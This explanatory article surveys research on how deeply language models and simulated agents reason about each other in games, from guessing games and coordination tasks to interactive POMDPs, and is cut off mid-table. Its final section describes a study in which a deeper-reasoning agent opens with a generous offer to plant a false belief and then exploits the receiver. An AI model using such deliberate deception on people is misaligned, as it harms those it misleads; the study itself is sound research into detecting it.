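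Kader and Lee gave the same games to six language models. Three were standard models: OpenAI's GPT-4, first released in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. The other three were reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before answering. They were OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both from 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode, from 2025. Each model answered every version of the group game 100 times. The table shows the estimates of τ.

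| Player | Two thirds of the average, 11 players | Two thirds of the average, 2 players | Four thirds of the average | Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| o1-preview | 4.4 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
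| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The human figures come from earlier experiments, and those for the two-thirds game have the weakness described above. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score in the last column because they almost always failed to give a best response when told the other player's guess.

In the familiar version of the game, where the target is two thirds of the average, most of the models appear to reason further than people. Their estimated depth falls sharply when the target is four thirds of the average, with five of the six models scoring 0. The logic is the same, but the equilibrium is now 100 and takes fewer steps to reach. Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 would guess 66.7, 88.9 and 100. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data included many discussions of the two-thirds version and few of the four-thirds version. If so, the high scores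 on the familiar version reflect, at least in part, exposure to those discussions.

The models also did less well in the 11–20 game. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned about as deeply as people, according to the level-k estimates. The others showed little reasoning beyond level 1, including o1-preview, which had the highest estimates in the guessing games.

When copies of the same model played the two-thirds game for ten rounds and saw the average after each, all except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended up guessing close to 0. When the multiplier was four thirds, they ended up close to 100. Models that do poorly at first can adapt to feedback, as people do, but their final guesses are then weak evidence of how far they would reason on their own.

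Trencsenyi and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on the two-player game in which 0 always wins, rewording the description to make it harder for a model to recognise. Average guesses were 29.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 11.2 for GPT-4o, compared with 35.6 for the students and 27.7 for the professionals. The usual conversion puts GPT-4o at almost level 4. But no model ever guessed 0, while a tenth of the students did. The models gave answers that suit a larger group, where the argument towards 0 has many steps, and missed the short argument that solves the two-player game.

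Trencsenyi and colleagues also had each model count the nested beliefs in its own written reasoning. The average counts ranged from 2.2 to 2.6, while the levels implied by the models' guesses ranged from 1.3 to 3.7. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o reported nearly the same count but made very different guesses. At least one of the two must be an inaccurate measure of how far the models reason.

### Why the right number is weak evidence

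A model that answers 0 in the group game may have worked through the elimination argument or repeated the textbook answer. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that behaviour alone can't show which of several possible processes produced it.

0 is also a bad guess in most groups of people. If a model guesses 0 alongside ten people whose guesses average 36.7, as in Nagel's experiment, the average of all eleven is 33.4 and the target is 22.2. Anyone who guessed between 0 and 44.5 is closer to the target than the model. A player with unlimited depth and a realistic view of the crowd would guess about 22, and so would a level 2 player. A scoring rule that rewards closeness to 0 ranks both below a model that repeats the equilibrium answer from memory.

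In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that language models recall a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game they recognise. The paper is a working draft by an independent researcher and covers one family of models, Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024. Teo tested models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

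In the guessing game, each model repeatedly gave the same one or two numbers, while people's guesses are spread over several levels of reasoning. Sampling with more randomness only widened the spread around those numbers. The largest model answered 44.44 at every setting. This is 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess that survives two rounds of elimination. The number appears in many explanations of the game, so the model may have either calculated it or memorized it.

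The 3-billion-parameter model's guesses depended on how much Teo had compressed it to save memory. It guessed about 0.9 with four bits per parameter, 44.5 with eight and 39.2 with sixteen. On the level-k scale, the four-bit guess is almost level 10, while the other two are below level 1. Since compression alone changed the level this much, the level is unlikely to measure strategic reasoning here.

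Teo's other evidence comes from a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player has 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot gives all four players 0.4 tokens each. Contributing nothing strictly dominates any other choice in a single round. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less. In the data Teo uses, their contributions fall by an average of 0.9 tokens per round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose.

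The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. In games with a fixed end, all settings except one produced no cut in its last-round contribution, even when the model was told in the prompt that the round was the last. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate cooperation with games that have no fixed end and did not reason backwards from the end.

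That explanation fits the results, but a trained habit of cooperating could also keep contributions high, even in a model that could do the backward reasoning. Behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The result may also not extend to stronger systems. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which larger models defected in the last round of a fixed-length game.

### Games in which every depth leads to a different action

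Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, address part of the identification problem by designing new games in which the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on all differ, up to the greatest depth they want to measure. Some games in earlier tests of language models do not meet this condition. For example, two players might have to divide a pool of items, with each getting what it asks for only if the two requests are compatible. Level 0 asks for some bundle, level 1 asks for everything else, and level 2 asks for the same bundle as level 0, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0.

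One of the new games is a modified 11–20 game. Players ask for an amount from 50 to 70, and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. Starting from 70, the successive best responses are 68, 66, 64 and so on, down to 50 at level 10. A model that subtracts 1 because it has memorized the published game gets the wrong answer.

A model could still find the pattern and subtract 2 each time. The researchers therefore also put five players in a ring, where each asks for an amount from 1 to 20. A player gets 10 extra for asking exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and 3 extra for asking exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If everyone starts at 20, the best responses are:

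20 → 17 → 14 → 11 → 18 → 15 → 12 → 19 → 16 → 13 → 20

At 20, 17 and 14, the best response is to undercut the neighbour on the left. At 11, that would mean asking for 8, but asking for 18 earns more despite its smaller bonus. The sequence therefore jumps up to 18 at level 4, where subtracting 3 again would give the wrong answer. Levels 0 to 9 each have a different action, and the sequence returns to its start at level 10.

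Zhang and Sarkar added an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay but only the higher bidder wins, and a demand game, in which two players claim parts of 20. In 2026, they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each model had to reason one level deeper than its opponent, at levels from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which it could look up and which included some random variation. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which the four models chose exactly the right action, with the least random set of past moves.

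| Game | Prompt describes the opponent's level | Model sees past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | Under 3% |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models could often calculate ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in this condition, mainly because it stopped one step short when the required level was above 4, although its individual best responses were correct. Kneeland's method and later versions of it target depths of about four in people, so these models can carry out much longer chains of reasoning than most human experiments are designed to measure.

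This is evidence of what the models can calculate rather than of the depth they would choose against an unknown partner, because the prompt gave them the opponent's level, which people in Nagel's experiment had to guess. When the models had to work out the level from past moves, their success depended heavily on the game. They also tended to reason several steps too far against opponents who did not reason at all, even when they had correctly identified the opponent in their written reasoning. At level 10 of the changed 11–20 game, where the right answer was 50, they chose the starting value of 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

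Zhang and Sarkar checked whether the models' written reasoning matched their actions. When models were given a description of the opponent, the expected level stated in a model's reasoning almost always matched the action it chose. When they were given past moves, each model was more accurate in trials where it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, had an accuracy of 21% in those trials and 10% in the rest. But these statements are not a reliable guide to which model reasons best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them in only 6% of trials, compared with 66% for DeepSeek, yet it was more accurate than DeepSeek whether or not it wrote them. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored all of this reasoning, so its mistakes affect the results.

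### An audit of strategic tests

Even a well-designed game gives false results if the software records moves that a model never made. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in their own earlier work. In February 2026, they had collected 1,855 games played among seven models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The games tested bluffing, cooperation and other strategic behaviour.

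The experiments limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving a visible answer, and the software silently entered a default move. In the bluffing game, Kimi K2 returned nothing in 1,274 of 1,280 turns, and the software recorded an honest-looking minimum claim each time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded an empty answer as defection. The first version of the paper reported that bluffing settled close to an equilibrium rate of 34%. Much of that trend came from the default moves, and the correct equilibrium rate for the situations measured was two thirds, not 34%.

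After correcting the data, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several ways of predicting choices they had held back from the analysis. Assuming a fixed bluffing rate for each model worked at least as well as any of the equilibrium-based methods they tried. So a model that bluffs about as often as equilibrium requires may just have a habit of bluffing at that rate.

Rewriting the instructions also changed how often one of the two models tested this way bluffed. When private values were low, which leaves the most room to bluff, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original instructions and 65% to 67% under two plainer descriptions of the same game. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 58% to 59% under all three versions. The plainer versions also displayed the permitted claims more clearly, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

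The same fault was particularly misleading in a sealed-bid auction used as a comparison, where the default for a missing answer was the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 gave no usable answer in 89% of its turns, so it looked like an almost perfect bidder in the records.

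## Partners with the same goal who misjudge each other's depth

In the 11–20 game, a player earns the bonus only by reasoning exactly one step further than the opponent, so a player who reasons too far or not far enough misses it. Partners who want the same outcome can fail to coordinate for a similar reason. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested pairs of language-model agents that share every reward. Earlier researchers had found that agents with higher-order theory of mind do not always cooperate better, and had blamed either the models' weakness at deep reasoning or the depth itself. Mu and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the partners' depths.

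### What an agent of each order does

Let *Q*(*s*, *p*, *a*) be the total reward the pair can expect in situation *s* if the partner takes action *p* and the agent takes action *a*, with later rewards counting for less. The definition of a ToM-*k* agent is recursive:

- A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and takes the action that looks best in situation *s*.
- For *k* of 1 or more, a ToM-*k* agent works out which action *p* a ToM-(*k* − 1) agent would take in the partner's place. It then takes the action *a* for which *Q*(*s*, *p*, *a*) is highest.

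Each agent above ToM-0 therefore assumes that its partner is exactly one order lower, and two such agents can't both be right. If Ana is a ToM-2 agent and Ben is a ToM-1 agent, Ana is right about Ben, but he wrongly assumes she is a ToM-0 agent. His mistake matters only if a ToM-0 agent would have acted differently from Ana.

Mu and colleagues use a simple game to show when it matters. Ana and Ben repeatedly choose between A and B without communicating. They get 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Each remembers only the other's last move. Suppose both have just chosen A:

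| Order | What the agent expects of its partner | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | Another A | Switches to B |
| ToM-1 | A switch to B | Stays with A |
| ToM-2 | Another A | Switches to B |
| ToM-3 | A switch to B | Stays with A |

Two ToM-0 agents both switch to B, then back to A, and never score. Two ToM-1 agents both stay with A, each expecting the other to move. If Ana is a ToM-0 agent and Ben is a ToM-1 agent, she switches, he stays, and they score immediately. They then keep scoring, because after a success an agent of any order repeats its move, expecting its partner to do the same.

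After a failure, the partners are in identical positions, so each order does the opposite of the order below it. A pair therefore succeeds if its orders differ by an odd number and fails otherwise. For example, ToM-0 and ToM-2 fail together, while ToM-0 and ToM-3 would succeed despite the wider gap. Adding one order to both partners does not help, because the difference stays the same. Correcting both partners' mistakes about each other's depth does not help either. If two ToM-1 agents each learn that the other is a ToM-1 agent, both expect the other to stay, so both switch.

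Mu and colleagues state their rule differently, calling two orders "aligned" if they are adjacent. They tested only orders 0 to 2, where two orders differ by an odd number only if they are adjacent, so the two rules make the same predictions for their experiments.

### Results for agents of fixed order

All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The software around the model set each agent's order. For a ToM-1 agent, for example, it prompted the model to predict what a ToM-0 partner would do, then included that prediction in the prompt for the agent's own action. The experiment therefore shows what happens when designers give agents particular depths, but not what depth the model would use unprompted.

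The researchers ran every pairing 30 times on each task. The choosing game lasted 15 rounds, so the highest possible score was 75. In one version, agents remembered the partner's last move, and in the other they saw how often the partner had chosen each option so far.

In two navigation tasks, each agent had to reach its own target on a small grid. The agents moved at the same time and could not enter the same square or swap places. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to step away from its target to let the other pass. In the last task, based on the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks in a symmetrical kitchen had to put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Runs that hit the time limit were counted as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

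| Pair | Points, last move remembered | Points, counts remembered | Steps, first grid | Steps, second grid | Steps, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 and ToM-0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-2 | 0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
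| ToM-1 and ToM-2 | 75 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

When agents remembered only the last move, every adjacent pair got the maximum score and every other pair scored zero, as the reasoning above predicts. When they saw counts, a pair that kept switching together built up nearly equal counts for A and B. The counts then gave the model little basis for choosing between them, and small random variations in its answers sometimes ended the deadlock. Two ToM-1 agents never escaped this way, because neither switched and their counts grew more unequal.

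The gap between 75 and 0 points depends partly on how the game began. The researchers started every run from a failed round because pairs whose first choices differ keep scoring whatever their orders. If the first choices had been random, about half of the mismatched pairs would have scored in all 15 rounds, and the average for mismatched pairs would have been about 37.5 points.

The grids and the kitchen are better evidence that the problem occurs outside a game built to show it. On the narrow grid, one partner has to give way, and partners who reason alike tend to both give way or both press on. Mismatched pairs almost always ran out of time there, while pairs at adjacent depths of reasoning needed seven or eight steps.

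### More good answers and noisier choices

Mu and colleagues also tried the choosing game with three actions. Partners still scored whenever they chose differently, so each move now had two good responses instead of one. The researchers also raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.1 to 0.9.

The pairs were no longer clearly divided. When agents remembered the last move, mismatched pairs averaged between 40.5 and 66 points. ToM-0 and ToM-1 together still earned about 74, but ToM-1 and ToM-2 earned only 46.5 or 61, depending on which agent was player 1. Two ToM-1 agents, which had scored nothing with two actions, earned 54.3. Agents choosing at random in every round would have averaged 50.

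A wrong prediction does less harm when there are two good answers. If Ana expects Ben to move from A to B, she can choose C, which still succeeds if he stays with A. Noise can free a deadlocked pair but can also disrupt one that would have coordinated without it. Because the researchers changed the number of good answers and the noise together, the separate effect of each can't be determined from the scores. Mu and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence that matching depths matters most when the best actions are clear and the agents choose them reliably. A difference in depth may matter little in a task with many acceptable ways to divide the work.

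### An agent that estimates its partner's order

The remedy that Mu and colleagues propose is an adaptive agent, which works out during play how its partner behaves. In each round it follows four steps:

1. It predicts what each of three hypothetical partners, a ToM-0, a ToM-1 and a ToM-2 agent, would do now.
2. It selects one of these predictions, favouring the hypothetical partners that have been right most often.
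3. It takes the action that fits best with that prediction.
4. It sees what the partner actually did and updates the record of each hypothetical partner.

Computer scientists call the problem in step 2 "prediction with expert advice." Mu and colleagues tested two standard solutions. Follow-the-leader counts each hypothetical partner's errors and uses the partner with the fewest. Hedge gives each partner a starting weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after every error. It then draws a partner at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

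In the kitchen, the adaptive agent could learn nothing about its partner's ToM order for the first four steps, because the cooks were not yet in each other's way. At step 5 both headed for the pot. A ToM-0 partner tried to enter the same square as the adaptive agent, while a ToM-1 partner anticipated the move and stayed put. The adaptive agent updated the weights it gave to the possible orders, and at step 6 it made way if the partner was ToM-0 and went ahead if the partner was ToM-1. An agent can distinguish orders only when they lead to different actions. In the two-action game, ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners always act the same way, so the agent can't tell them apart and doesn't need to.

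The table gives the adaptive agent's results as player 1, with the last move remembered in the choosing game.

| Partner | Points, follow-the-leader | Points, Hedge | Second grid, follow-the-leader | Second grid, Hedge | Kitchen, follow-the-leader | Kitchen, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | 75.0 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| ToM-1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 52.2 | 57.6 |
| ToM-2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
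| Its own copy | 0.0 | 68.2 | 27.2 | 8.6 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

With partners of fixed order, both rules did nearly as well as an agent whose order already suited the partner's. Follow-the-leader usually did slightly better because it settles on an answer faster. When paired with a copy of itself, however, follow-the-leader scored nothing in the choosing game and nearly always ran out of time on the narrow grid.

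### Why two copies can fail together

Two copies of follow-the-leader start with the same record and make the same mistakes at the same time. All three hypothetical partners begin with no errors, and the scores against fixed partners suggest that the rule breaks this tie in favour of ToM-0. Each copy then expects the other to switch, so both stay. Only the hypothetical ToM-1 partner predicted this, so each copy now expects the other to stay again, and both switch. Every hypothetical partner then has one error, and the cycle repeats. Although each hypothetical partner is right in about half of the rounds, follow-the-leader always selects one whose next prediction is wrong.

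Two copies of Hedge can make different draws even when their weights are the same. In the first round, each copy has a two-thirds chance of drawing ToM-0 or ToM-2, which both predict a switch, so it stays. It has a one-third chance of drawing ToM-1 and switching. The copies therefore choose differently with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 4/9. Once they have differed, all three hypothetical partners predict that the other will repeat its move, so the copies keep choosing differently for the rest of the game. Continuing this calculation through the later rounds gives an expected score of about 68.6, close to the 68.2 that Mu and colleagues measured.

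Hedge's success against its copy therefore comes more from randomness than from estimating depth correctly. Two agents that toss a coin after every failure and repeat their moves after every success would, on average, first make different moves in round two. They would earn about 70 points without modelling each other.

Both rules have mathematical bounds on regret, which here means how many more errors the agent makes than if it had relied on the best single hypothetical partner throughout. Over *T* rounds with *N* hypothetical partners, Hedge's regret is at most of order √(*T* log *N*) in the worst case. For follow-the-leader, Mu and colleagues give a bound of order log *T* when conditions are stable, which they are not if the partner is also adapting. Even low regret would not ensure coordination with such a partner, because every hypothetical partner may predict its actions badly.

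The copies of follow-the-leader did much better in the kitchen, where they took 51.2 steps, about the same as copies of Hedge. Mu and colleagues think matching depths generally matters less in the kitchen because agents there have more actions to choose from and make less exact decisions. This may explain why the copies escaped their deadlock there.

Mu and colleagues also tested the adaptive agent in the kitchen with two kinds of partner that do not use language models: a planning program and an agent that had learned to play by training within a population of agents. Averaged over different partners, follow-the-leader took 48.1 steps, Hedge 49.2 and the trained agent 49.1, so adapting gave almost no advantage over ordinary training. The adaptive agent mostly classed both partners as ToM-0. They conclude that neither partner has a genuine theory of mind, but the weights show only that the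 ToM-0 prediction fitted the partners' behaviour best.

### Earlier simulations and the role of each partner

Weighting orders of theory of mind by how well they have predicted behaviour is older than language-model agents. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that could reason at any order up to a maximum. Each agent kept a confidence between 0 and 1 in every order above zero. It lowered its confidence in an order after a wrong prediction, and raised it after a correct one only if no lower order had made the same prediction. This kept agents from crediting an opponent with more depth than was needed to explain its behaviour.

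These agents played zero-sum games such as rock–paper–scissors. First- and second-order reasoning clearly helped, while higher orders added little. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found a similar pattern among trading agents, with diminishing returns beyond the second order.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij also studied full cooperation, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. In the game, a Sender and a Receiver each have a token at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Only the Sender knows where both tokens should end up. The Sender moves first, and the Receiver has to infer her own target from the route he takes. Both then learn whether they succeeded, but after a failure the Receiver does not learn where she should have gone.

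Two ToM-0 agents learn opposite lessons from a failure. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left to point to square 3, and the Receiver goes to square 6. He concludes that this route will send her to square 6 next time, while she concludes that it means any square except 6. A ToM-1 Receiver avoids this problem by considering what the Sender has just learned, and takes the route to mean square 6 from then on. But a ToM-1 Sender may expect her to react like a ToM-0 Receiver and avoid square 6. If both partners adjust because they assume the other is ToM-0, they misunderstand each other again.

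The table shows how many attempts failed, on average, before two partners had succeeded with every possible pair of targets. In one setting, Senders choosing between equally promising routes took the shortest. In the other, they preferred short routes that passed through the Receiver's target.

| Sender | Receiver | Failures, shortest route | Failures, route through the Receiver's target |
|---|---|---|---|
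| ToM-0 | ToM-0 | 771 | 776 |
| ToM-0 | ToM-1 | 49 | 7 |
| ToM-0 | ToM-2 | 290 | 109 |
| ToM-1 | ToM-1 | 139 | 85 |
| ToM-1 | ToM-2 | 108 | 13 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-1 | 52 | 0 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-2 | 144 | 0 |

With the shortest routes, a ToM-0 Sender and a ToM-1 Receiver did best, and raising either partner's order led to more failures. This supports the claim that partners can reason too deeply about each other. But when routes passed through the Receiver's target, two ToM-2 agents never failed, so equal depth is not always a problem. Equal depth leads A and B to make identical moves in their game, but it doesn't have this effect on the Sender and Receiver because they have different tasks. The Sender and Receiver also share a convention about which routes are natural, and a ToM-2 Sender can use it to find a route that the Receiver will interpret in only one way.

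People seem to rely on such conventions. In an earlier experiment that de Weerd and colleagues cite, human pairs succeeded in more than 95% of trials where their tokens had the same shape.

### Choosing a partner by predictability

An agent can look for a partner it already predicts well instead of adapting to the one it is given. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built programming teams with one manager agent and four engineer agents. The manager used either first- or second-order theory of mind to predict what the engineers would do. The researchers measured cooperation by the share of engineers whose actions the manager predicted closely enough.

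They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, ToM-2 managers scored lower than ToM-1 managers with all five models by the fifth round. With Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, ToM-2 managers scored 57% and ToM-1 managers scored 67%. On MBPP, the ToM-2 managers had caught up with or passed the ToM-1 managers with four of the five models by that round.

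Shao and colleagues suggest that ToM-2 agents overthink and expect conflicts, which makes them more cautious. However, they measured accurate prediction, which is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate. Mu and colleagues later gave an explanation that fits at least as well. Only the manager had theory of mind, so a ToM-2 manager may have credited the engineers with reasoning they did not do.

Shao and colleagues tested a remedy that matches agents by how well they predict each other's actions, so their order matters only through its effect on those predictions. Each agent prefers partners whose actions it has predicted within a set margin of error. The procedure looks for a stable matching, in which no two agents would both rather work with each other than with their current partners. If an agent's predictions become too inaccurate, it asks for a new match.

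Matching raised the cooperation scores, and by the fifth round ToM-2 managers did at least as well as ToM-1 managers on HumanEval. Some of that gain is automatic, because managers now chose engineers by the same quantity that the score measures. Code quality is more independent evidence. On HumanEval, an existing team system without matching passed 85.4% of the tests at the first attempt, compared with 87.2% for matched teams with a ToM-1 manager and 90.0% with a ToM-2 manager. These differences are modest, and the comparison does not separate the effects of matching and theory of mind.

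### Equal and slightly unequal computing power

Having exactly equal computing power can also keep two players from settling into stable play. Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, study players who commit in advance to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats forever. The paper defines a player's power as the length of the repeating part, which is different from depth of reasoning.

The main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both players repeat sequences of the same length, each position in one sequence always meets the same position in the other. At least one player wins no more than half the rounds. That player could switch to a sequence with the right answer at every position and gain at least half a point per round. This is true however long the sequences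 are, so the players never come close to an equilibrium.

If the lengths are *n* and *n* + 1, every position in one sequence meets every position in the other equally often. A player then can't tailor each move to the opponent's, and can respond only to how often the opponent shows each side. Suppose one player wants a match and repeats heads, tails, while the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Each wins three of every six rounds. The first player could win four by always showing tails, a gain of only one sixth of a point per round. Longer sequences can reduce the possible gain towards zero.

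Li and Deng prove a general version for two players whose power grows without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks towards zero. Such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some stage onwards, their powers are never exactly equal. Li and Deng assume that both players always use their full power. If the players may choose shorter sequences, one player in matching pennies can always gain at least a third of a point per round by changing strategy.

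Li and Deng interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a reason for AI agents to keep trading, but this is a loose reading because the model has no prices or goods. The lack of an equilibrium in matching pennies also depends on the players having opposed interests. In Ana and Ben's game, two sequences of equal length that differ at every position would give both players the maximum score, so neither would want to change. Players of equal power could therefore still score, but they would have to settle who plays which sequence.

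## How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

Partners with a common goal can both gain when one reasons a layer deeper than the other. When their interests conflict, the deeper agent can predict how the other will interpret its moves and choose moves that mislead it. The shallower agent may not notice, because it considers only opponents simpler than the one it faces.

### A state that includes the other agent

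Researchers often simulate such agents with the interactive POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) developed this model from an older one, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a single agent that can't see the state of its surroundings directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

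The standard example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Ana loses 100 points if she opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if she opens the other. She can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which she hears from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, she should open a door only if she is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. After one growl from the left she is 85% sure the tiger is there, and after two she is 97% sure.

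Now suppose that Ben plays at the same doors. Whenever either of them opens one, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again. Ana can't see what Ben does, but she hears with 90% accuracy whether a door creaks. In an ordinary POMDP, she can treat Ben only as noise, with a fixed chance that a door opens on each turn. In an interactive POMDP, the state includes both the tiger's location and a model of Ben. The model may be a simple rule, such as that he acts at random, or it may describe him as a rational agent with his own preferences and beliefs, including beliefs about Ana.

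Let *b*(*s*, *m*) be the probability that Ana gives to physical state *s* and model *m* of Ben. If Ben may have taken action *a*, and Ana then observes *o*, her new belief is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*a* | *m*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × P(*m*′ | *m*, *a*, *s*′).

The sum covers every earlier state, model and action of Ben's, and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula leaves out her own action, which she knows. She finds P(*a* | *m*) by solving Ben's decision problem as he would see it. She finds the last factor by considering what Ben may have heard and how it would have changed his beliefs.

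For example, suppose Ana has heard one growl from the left and listens again. Based on her model of Ben, she expects him to open the right-hand door with 20% probability and to listen with 80%. She hears a second growl from the left and a creak from the right. She is now only 88% sure that the tiger is on the left, because Ben has probably reset the game. With one move left, she should not open a door.

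### Why an agent can't look above its own depth

Since no computer can work through endless layers of belief, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit how deeply each agent reasons. An agent of depth 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. An agent of depth 1 also has beliefs about agents of depth 0, and an agent of depth *k* can model others only up to depth *k* − 1. This guarantees that the calculation ends, but the computation required grows steeply with depth. With *M* models at each level, depth *k* requires solving on the order of *M*ᵏ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level, although the number of possible plans remains a problem.

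The limit on depth follows from this construction. If Ana could model a Ben of depth *k*, she would have depth *k* + 1. More computing power can increase her depth, but it can't remove the limit. To be optimal against every opponent, she would need a complete model of one who is modelling her, and that model would have to contain itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem, where no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

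### Posing as a random sender

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated what a deeper agent can do with this advantage. Their agents played an ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. They split the unit as proposed if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if it rejects the offer.

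The receiver is a ToM-0 agent. It tries to work out from the offers which of three simple senders it faces, none of which models the receiver at all:

| Sender | Its offers | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every amount from 0 to 1 is equally likely | Accept, because rejecting changes nothing |
| Selfish, wants to keep at least 0.1 | Start near 0 and rise after a rejection | Reject until the offers are high enough |
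| Selfish, wants to keep at least 0.5 | The same, but stop at 0.5 | Reject until the offers are high enough |

The receiver does well against these three senders. It usually identifies which one it faces within a few offers, and it gets the selfish ones to offer more by rejecting low amounts.

A ToM-1 sender can simulate this process and predict that the receiver will stop rejecting offers once it believes they are random. The sender therefore opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

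The low offers don't expose the sender, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence. Offers of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same chance, 1 in 1,331, as offers of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. The receiver also compares only the three senders it knows, so it can tell which of them explains the offers best, but not whether all three explain them badly.

A receiver that believes the sender is random expects to get about half of each unit on average. Alon and colleagues found that a ToM-1 sender that wanted at least 0.1 for itself kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one that wanted at least 0.5 kept 70% more. The sender deceived the receiver without being programmed to, because giving up some money in the first round to plant a false belief maximised its own reward over the 12 rounds.

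### The same trick in a zero-sum game

The second test is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two games, and the players repeat it for 12 rounds. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player never does, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player:

| Game and row | Left | Middle | Right |
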